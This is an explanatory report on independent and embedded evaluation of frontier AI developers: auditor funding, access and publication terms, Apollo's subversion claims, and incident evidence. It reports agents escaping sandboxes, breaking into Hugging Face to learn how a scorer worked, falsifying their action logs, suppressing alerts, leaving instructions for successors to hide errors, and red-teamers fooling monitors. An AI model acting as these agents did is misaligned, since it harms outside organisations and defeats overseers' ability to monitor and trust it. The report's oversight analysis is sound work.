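An internal auditor can see more than most outsiders and can warn the board before a release, but its staff depend on the company for their jobs. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit departments independent enough to give the public credible assurance. Anthropic's February report is a small example. The company reviewed it internally, but the miscounted survey answer remained in the published version until METR objected. A full audit department might have caught the error, but outsiders would still have had to trust the department.

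### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

An evaluator's independence from the developer depends partly on who funds it. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators generally relied on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The publicly funded UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

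The usual example of the risk in company-paid audits is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen could therefore end up auditing work it had helped design, and a critical audit could have cost it more than $50 million in fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, the United States tightened its rules on auditor independence and created a board to inspect auditors' work, but companies continued to pay their own auditors.

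AI evaluators could face the same conflict. If an organisation designed a biology test for a developer and later audited that developer, it would have a reason to defend its own test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep consulting and auditing strictly apart, disclose their financial ties and never accept fees that depend on the result.

Even an auditor paid a fixed fee hopes for another contract. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients. Few companies build frontier models, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors may need a higher limit or clients that don't build them.

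An auditor's personal interests can matter as much as their organisation's. Many qualified people have worked for AI developers and still own shares they cannot easily sell, and others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Strict rules would shrink an already small pool of experts. As a compromise, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

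A developer that chooses its auditor can pick a lenient one or restrict the scope of the audit. Most current assessments are done under confidential contracts, so readers often cannot tell whether the developer has done either. Standard contract terms would help, particularly if they guaranteed a minimum level of access and the right to publish. Evaluators that take no fee are also under pressure to be lenient, because a developer they criticise may refuse them access to its next model.

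### Pooled funding or company payment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite spending levels of $19 billion to $100 billion, so each contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, comparable to the average audit fee of a large American company. Brundage and colleagues' estimate implies that $10 million would pay for about ten AAL-2 audits at the minimum price.

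An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set qualifications for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and rotate those who had worked with one developer for a long time. Developers could no longer punish a critical auditor by giving the next contract to someone else. But Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund with money from its founding members. While contributions remained voluntary, the companies could still jointly threaten to withdraw if the fund's auditors became too demanding.

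Public funding would remove that threat, and the UK AI Security Institute shows that a government can support a large technical team. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do the work alone, because governments struggle to match private salaries and keep up with new models. Governments can also change their priorities. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors supervised by a public body, which would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

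The best argument for company-paid audits is that they can begin immediately. No legislature has to create a levy, rival companies do not have to agree on a budget, and the cost falls on the business whose product needs checking. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as proof that companies will pay for certification when customers avoid uncertified goods. Buyers of AI could create the same demand by refusing unaudited models. But companies might seek the cheapest report that satisfies those buyers, since a buyer who cannot tell AAL-1 from AAL-2 has no reason to pay for the better one.

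Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular funding model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work, but they call for progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from companies paying their auditors directly. A developer could adopt part of the pooled model sooner by paying for the audit while an outside body chooses the auditor and sets the scope. Anthropic's Trust has the power to approve reviewers, which is a step in this direction, although Anthropic still selects them.

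## Evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal models, records or staff, while most outside reviewers examine a finished model or the developer's report about it. METR carried out the first such embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. Six months later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, and negotiations began over what the evaluators could see and publish.

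### What tests of the final model miss

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the last checkpoint shortly before release is not enough. Staff may use a model long before customers do, and a misaligned model could use that time to run copies of itself without permission or corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use and how staff respond to an alarm. Test results can also be distorted if a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo points to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during internal testing, too early for a check of the final model to have prevented it.

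Training can also hide a fault. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Suppose Model X did the same halfway through its training but had stopped by the end. It may have lost the habit or learned not to leave evidence, and a test of the final model could look identical in both cases. An evaluator with the training records could check whether the instructions stopped just after the developer began to penalise them, which would make concealment more plausible.

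Apollo Research wants "training-run assessments" by outsiders to become a standard part of AI safety. The assessors would examine intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, the rewards it received and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators working inside a company would have access like an employee's to infrastructure, people and documents. If the developer of Model X claimed that its monitors catch misbehaving agents, an outsider with a copy of the model could test the agent but not the monitors. An embedded evaluator could try to evade the monitors, read the resulting alerts and ask the staff on duty how they responded. The evaluator could also follow up unexpected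 findings immediately instead of negotiating for another document.

Charnock and colleagues also expect on-site evaluation to improve security in one respect, because sensitive material can stay in the building. But evaluators on site will come across secrets unrelated to their task. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover misconduct, and helping evaluators takes staff time. These difficulties are not unique to AI, since nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already accept inspectors on site.

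### METR's assessments in 2026

In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using an unredacted copy, a draft internal review and interviews with key employees. METR drew on much more evidence for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to specific non-public information such as how the companies used them.

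METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It examined what the agents could do, whether they would attempt harm and whether safeguards would stop them.

METR tested agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public reports, private company reports and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case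 outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so the assessment would need to be repeated often. In an update thanking its donors, METR calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind.

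In the only embedded part of the work, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent and trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. METR nevertheless judged that models of the time would find this very hard because, unlike a person, who can plan silently, they had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. A monitor reading the researcher's notes would have caught the attack almost immediately.

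That inference holds only while a model's written reasoning reveals its plans. METR supported this assumption with experiments and information about how the models were built, but it also had to rely on the companies' word that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

METR and Redwood Research then worked inside OpenAI on two separate projects in July and August.

| Assessment | Time and people | Main limits | What the public received |
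|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agent monitors | One researcher, three weeks | Covered only some of the monitors | Findings in the Frontier Risk Report |
| The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI | Six days over three visits | Evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data | A detailed report with redactions |
| OpenAI's agent monitors | One researcher from each group, July 21 to August 11 | Covered the system only as it stood up to July 21 | A broad summary |

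The incident investigation shows why a fixed visit can be too short. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood originally planned to visit for two days. They noticed gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on their last visit. If they had left on schedule, they would have written their report without it. Charnock and colleagues note that even with the extra time, they had so much material that they had to delegate substantial analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

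OpenAI redacted non-public information from the incident report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Readers can't tell where an evaluator has softened a criticism, as they can with a marked redaction.

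The monitoring project had stricter publication terms. The evaluators could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them, and their company-issued devices never left the premises. The evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public received only the summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

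OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The assessment is therefore good evidence that the monitors had flaws in July, but much weaker evidence that they were sound afterwards. The evaluators could have tested the fixes by returning briefly to repeat the successful attacks.

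### Conditions for credible evaluation

Two documents from September 2026 set out terms that would avoid some of these problems. Charnock and colleagues compare options for designing an assessment and recommend a set of them. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists five conditions. More than 100 people had signed the letter by the time it was published on September 18, and Reuters counted more than 200 signatories in October.

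| Issue | Charnock and colleagues | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of staff who do similar risk assessments or senior alignment researchers; the developer must explain refusals | Equal to that of highly privileged employees, with candid one-on-one conversations |
| Independence | Terms protecting it, agreed in advance | No ownership by developers, no other significant business with them and no payment that depends on findings |
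| Timing | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | No set schedule |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least quarterly, stating whether any redactions are material | Findings and evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process |
| Serious concerns | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body | Prompt, unfiltered communication with the board |

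The letter puts more emphasis on protecting evaluators. The Forum wants safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. It also wants each developer to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would prevent a developer from escaping criticism by picking one sympathetic evaluator.

Charnock and colleagues describe in more detail what should happen after an evaluator reports a problem. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepts, explain how it will carry them out and report its progress. This rule would have required OpenAI to account publicly for its repairs to the monitors. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments start with monitoring, the security controls on internal agents, and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend), and later extend to other areas, such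 as the protection of model weights.

The two sets of recommendations overlap partly because some of the same people support both. Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper helped write the paper and signed the letter. Leaders of Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a member of METR's policy staff also signed the letter. Evaluators would gain from wider access, but the conditions would bar them from other significant business with the developers they assess.

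### Anthropic and Faculty

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published the same day as the Forum's letter, announced Anthropic's first partner. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic said evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", which would let them watch models during training, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also said many details were unsettled.

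Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, but it thinks pooled or government funding should eventually replace such payments, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Forum's conditions allow a developer to pay as long as the fee does not depend on the findings. They also exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. To judge Faculty's independence, readers would therefore need to know what else Accenture buys from or sells to Anthropic.

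AFP reports that Anthropic was also in talks with METR, which would pay for its own part of the work. Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic, citing its connections with people who work for the company or invest in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it, which could be true even if those connections exist.

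Anthropic promised to announce more evaluators besides Accenture within weeks, and Accenture planned to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. An evaluator that works for several developers depends less on any one of them and can compare their practices, but each developer may worry that its secrets will reach the others.

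### Who controls publication

That worry became central to the negotiations over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One said the companies were considering having employees observe evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

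By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that not all of its discussions fit the description of it as seeking significant control. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. If Faculty counts as a new firm, Anthropic could block a report from the evaluator it chose and pays.

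OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Under the terms of its summer monitoring project, however, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. Both groups expected greater transparency in future work, so OpenAI may have changed its terms since then, but the practice it described did not apply to all of its earlier agreements.

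Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete description of an unpatched monitor could help an agent or attacker evade it, and a rival could copy a published training method. But the same details may determine whether a model is safe. If an evaluator finds that a reward encouraged Model X to hide mistakes, the reward may be both a trade secret and the main evidence for the finding. The evaluator could still publish the conclusion, state that the developer had removed material evidence, and describe its type. Readers would then know that they had to trust the evaluator for part of the argument.

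Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without agreed standards, developers could use their control over access to influence what evaluators report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessors would get "deep access" to internal systems and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. The scope and terms below come from the announcements that thezvi quotes.

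| Evaluator | Scope | Length and publication terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a broader monitoring assessment still needs agreement | First phase covers this one run |
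| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after initial training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published as work proceeds |

OpenAI may redact confidential information before assessors publish. The restriction on Transluce is significant because internal models are the hardest for outsiders to learn about by other means. Transluce's public report could show that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but leave readers unsure whether they worked on the models OpenAI's staff used.

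METR will study a reinforcement-learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. It will be able to sample checkpoints, records of attempts and alerts from OpenAI's monitors, and to choose its own priorities within the agreed limits. If a model misbehaved in one of every 100,000 attempts, a random sample of 10,000 would contain no examples about 90% of the time. METR would need a random sample of about 300,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one, though it might need fewer if it used alerts or targeted searches to decide where to look.

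Goodfire's role is closer to engineering support than an audit, and thezvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But an organisation that helps debug a training run would later have an interest in finding that the run went well.

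### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's assessment begins with specific claims about OpenAI's models. Its subject is subversion, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
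2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

One report will cover the first claim and another the other three. Each will explain Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. This makes it harder to present an unanswered question as a favourable result.

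The two claims need different evidence. For the first, Apollo could look for tasks on which a model earned more reward by disabling a check than by working honestly. One such task would count against the claim, but finding none would support it only if Apollo had examined enough of the training data. For the second, Apollo could try to provoke subversion in models and checkpoints, but a model that recognised the test might behave well.

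The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors recorded no attempts in a million internal sessions, that would be reassuring only if they would have detected one. Apollo could test the fourth claim by having a model carry out a harmless act of sabotage and checking whether its written reasoning revealed the plan. If half of such plans did not show up in the reasoning, the million clean sessions would be much weaker evidence.

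According to UA.News, Apollo will have access to relevant code and datasets, as well as training records with the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. Its access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The narrow claims make the assessment manageable, but it could miss a serious problem that fits none of them. A broader search for misbehaviour would be better at finding such a problem, but might not reach a clear verdict on any claim.

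Apollo's six-person team, working full time for four months, could provide about 100 person-weeks of investigation, compared with three person-weeks for METR's first visit to Anthropic, though the extra time cannot replace records that OpenAI withholds.

### Conversations and attestations

Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

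Suppose an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for three weeks. If Apollo found the gap in the logs, it could publish that finding. Without the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the gap. If OpenAI agreed, Apollo could report the gap on the company's authority. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that a missing attestation had weakened its verdict on internal use, but not that an engineer had described a three-week gap.

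The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken or pass on rumours. An attestation also makes the company accountable for a statement that might otherwise remain anonymous. However, if a true account has no other support, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Readers would learn that OpenAI had refused, but not whether the refusal concealed a serious failure, protected a secret or corrected a mistake. Asking OpenAI for confirmation could also expose the employee if only a few people knew the fact.

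Apollo calls its right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". Readers can then lower their confidence in a verdict when evidence is missing, but they still do not see the evidence. Brundage and colleagues associate heavy reliance on attestations with their lowest assurance level. Apollo's report will be more convincing where it can cite records rather than attestations.

### Is the access "employee-like"?

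In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics of the November agreements think they fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none had access to Slack, the company's messaging system. Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches its team.

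These limits matter most for discovering unexpected problems. An evaluator who already suspects that a monitor failed can request its logs, but one who doesn't might learn of the failure from a casual message or a worried engineer, and the agreements make both less likely.

thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's work is narrower than it had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR had suggested a broad survey of misalignment, including analysis of internal incidents. Even so, thezvi welcomed the agreements as a first step with credible partners.

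OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that these assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

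Ahmad's description and the critics' can both be accurate, because evaluators can have deep access in one area and none in another. But an employee doing a comparable risk assessment could normally message colleagues and pursue a new question without amending a contract. Charnock and colleagues and the Forum both adopt some form of this standard, and the published terms do not meet it. The terms have to be negotiated because there is no industry standard for access, but that does not change what Altman promised.

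### The dismissed employees

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about six weeks before it announced the agreements. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI had parted ways with them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

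The researchers disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

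Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited the company to put any specific concerns in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers said in their open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking openly.

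OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a breach beyond what the letter described. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the researchers about preserving the ability to monitor models and remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

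Outsiders cannot tell which account of the motive is correct without the investigation's findings or the messages in question. The dismissal could still affect evaluations, because an employee who knows that OpenAI dismissed METR's main contact, and who has seen no clear account of what he did wrong, has good reason to say little to an assessor. Written rules on what staff may share, with protection for anyone who follows them, would reduce that risk whichever account is correct.

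## Incidents as evidence for and against safety claims

Embedded evaluators look for weaknesses before anything goes wrong, but evidence from incidents can settle some questions that tests leave open.

### Refutations, rates and silence

One confirmed incident refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If the developer of Model X claims that agents in its test environment can't reach the internet, and one agent does, the claim is false. The developer can fix the fault and make the claim again, but then needs evidence that the fix works.

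One incident doesn't establish how often such failures happen. Estimating the rate also requires the exposure, which is the number of runs or users for which the failure could have occurred. One failure in 100 runs is a rate of 1%, while one in 10 million is a rate 100,000 times lower. Insurers also need the exposure to price a loss.

A lack of reported incidents is also ambiguous, because the agents may have behaved well or nobody may have noticed what they did. The rule that n clean runs put the failure rate below about 3/n assumes that testers notice every failure. If monitors catch only a share d of incidents, the 95% upper limit becomes:

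p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

A million runs with no recorded incident support an upper bound on the incident rate of 3 in a million if the monitors catch every incident, and 30 in a million if they catch a tenth of them. If nobody monitored the runs, the clean record sets no limit on the rate.

### What OpenAI had claimed

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep agents away from the internet and usually from each other. It had switched off some safeguards for these tests. Agents escaped, coordinated and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, taking credentials, private code and a limited amount of internal data.

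OpenAI had made several relevant claims. In May, it wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it builds "for safety at every step". According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), California's attorney general, who later sued the company, alleges that it had assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. In July, shortly before disclosing its role in the breach, OpenAI described replaying a small set of internal cases of model misbehaviour. A new monitoring system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything the system missed to be of low severity.

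The first of these claims is too vague for any incident to refute. The breach shows that the second was wrong, if OpenAI made it in those terms. The third may still be true, because it concerned models that staff were using for their work, and OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors were not running on the hacking tests at all. OpenAI had not presented the July result as evidence about all its internal agents, and a reader who took it that way would have been mistaken.

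### The missed warnings

The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reached the internet and left messages for one another | An internal team saw some of this, but its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
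| July 5 | Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown party | The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
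| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, as KQED reported, days before OpenAI made the connection. The lack of reported escapes from OpenAI's tests before then did not show that the tests were secure, because OpenAI had several signs of trouble and either misread them or failed to pass them on.

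OpenAI wrote in its technical report on this failure that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post the same day that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took the stronger view, reporting that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood published their findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and estimated from it that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

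OpenAI and the investigators agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13. It did not cover the escapes in May, the safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's planned repairs or how training had produced the behaviour. METR had earlier said an independent investigation should establish that last point, according to The Decoder.

| Question | OpenAI's account | METR and Redwood's account |
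|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | Largely to look up solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked |
| Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents | About 95% the research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| What happened in May? | Agents reached the internet and exchanged messages | Out of scope |
| Would other safeguards have helped? | The current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach | Out of scope, though the filters used for customers would probably have blocked many of the actions |

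The difference over motive matters for prevention. In July, Fortune (2026) had also reported that the agents were looking for answers. If that were the whole explanation, OpenAI could remove the temptation by keeping answers off the internet. But many agents already had the correct answer and kept going, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI acknowledges this in its own blog post, so its details fit METR's explanation better than its summary does. (OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.)

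Some agents also tampered with the evidence. METR found that at least 20% of the agents had considered altering the records of their actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsifications it found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. METR read the transcripts using AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It noticed no lies in these agents' analysis, but was not confident it would have detected any.

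Records outside OpenAI provide some independent support. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. That match is good evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack, regardless of what the agents did to their transcripts.

### One breach, several rates

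METR's counts give very different rates depending on which agents are in the denominator. About 700 took part in the attack.

| Group of agents | Size | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All those launched in the tests | Tens of thousands | 1.4%, if there were 50,000 |
| Those that used the shared message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Those on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

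These figures don't show how often a round of testing leads to a breach. To estimate that, readers would need to know how many similar rounds OpenAI had run and how well it had monitored them. The 700 participants are closer to one incident than to 700, because the agents recruited and encouraged one another.

The test was also unusual because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to cheat. OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during this test and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If the original rate were 1%, a 100-fold drop would still leave 100 attempts in a million runs.

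### The claims that changed

OpenAI had to give up the claim that its sandbox kept agents isolated. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluations that let them use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's description of the models also changed. On July 21 it attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By August it was describing the second model as a research prototype that it never intended to release. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI also said its next model, Astra, was not involved. But the technical report says that a different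 model from Astra's family took administrator control of some of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. That is indirect evidence about Astra, since the two models had different later training, but it is more relevant than "not involved" suggests.

The replacement claim, that current monitors would have caught the agents in time, is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve a monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour. If the deployed version includes those improvements, it should be expected to succeed on the same incident. An alarm also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the alert on June 27. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*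 (2026). A fairer test would use kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor's designers had not seen.

### Late and missing reports

OpenAI informed Hugging Face within a day of discovering the connection, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public. In another case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access.

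Those 84 days include two delays. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the access, depending on when in August it did so, which is a failure of detection. It then took another 10 to 40 days to notify the government. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay but not the second. Anyone counting notified incidents in July or August would have missed this case.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). At least one failure had therefore gone unreported for about three months. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The disclosure refutes any claim that Anthropic's evaluations could not affect outsiders, but the number of breached organisations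 is not enough to compare the danger of Anthropic's testing with that of OpenAI's. That comparison would also require the number of evaluations each company ran and how thoroughly each searched its records, because a company that searches harder may find more incidents even if its models behave better.

A company may also know about an event and decide that it doesn't count as a reportable incident. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki with about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI officials had known about the episode. The company later said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour already reported, according to CNA's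 *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

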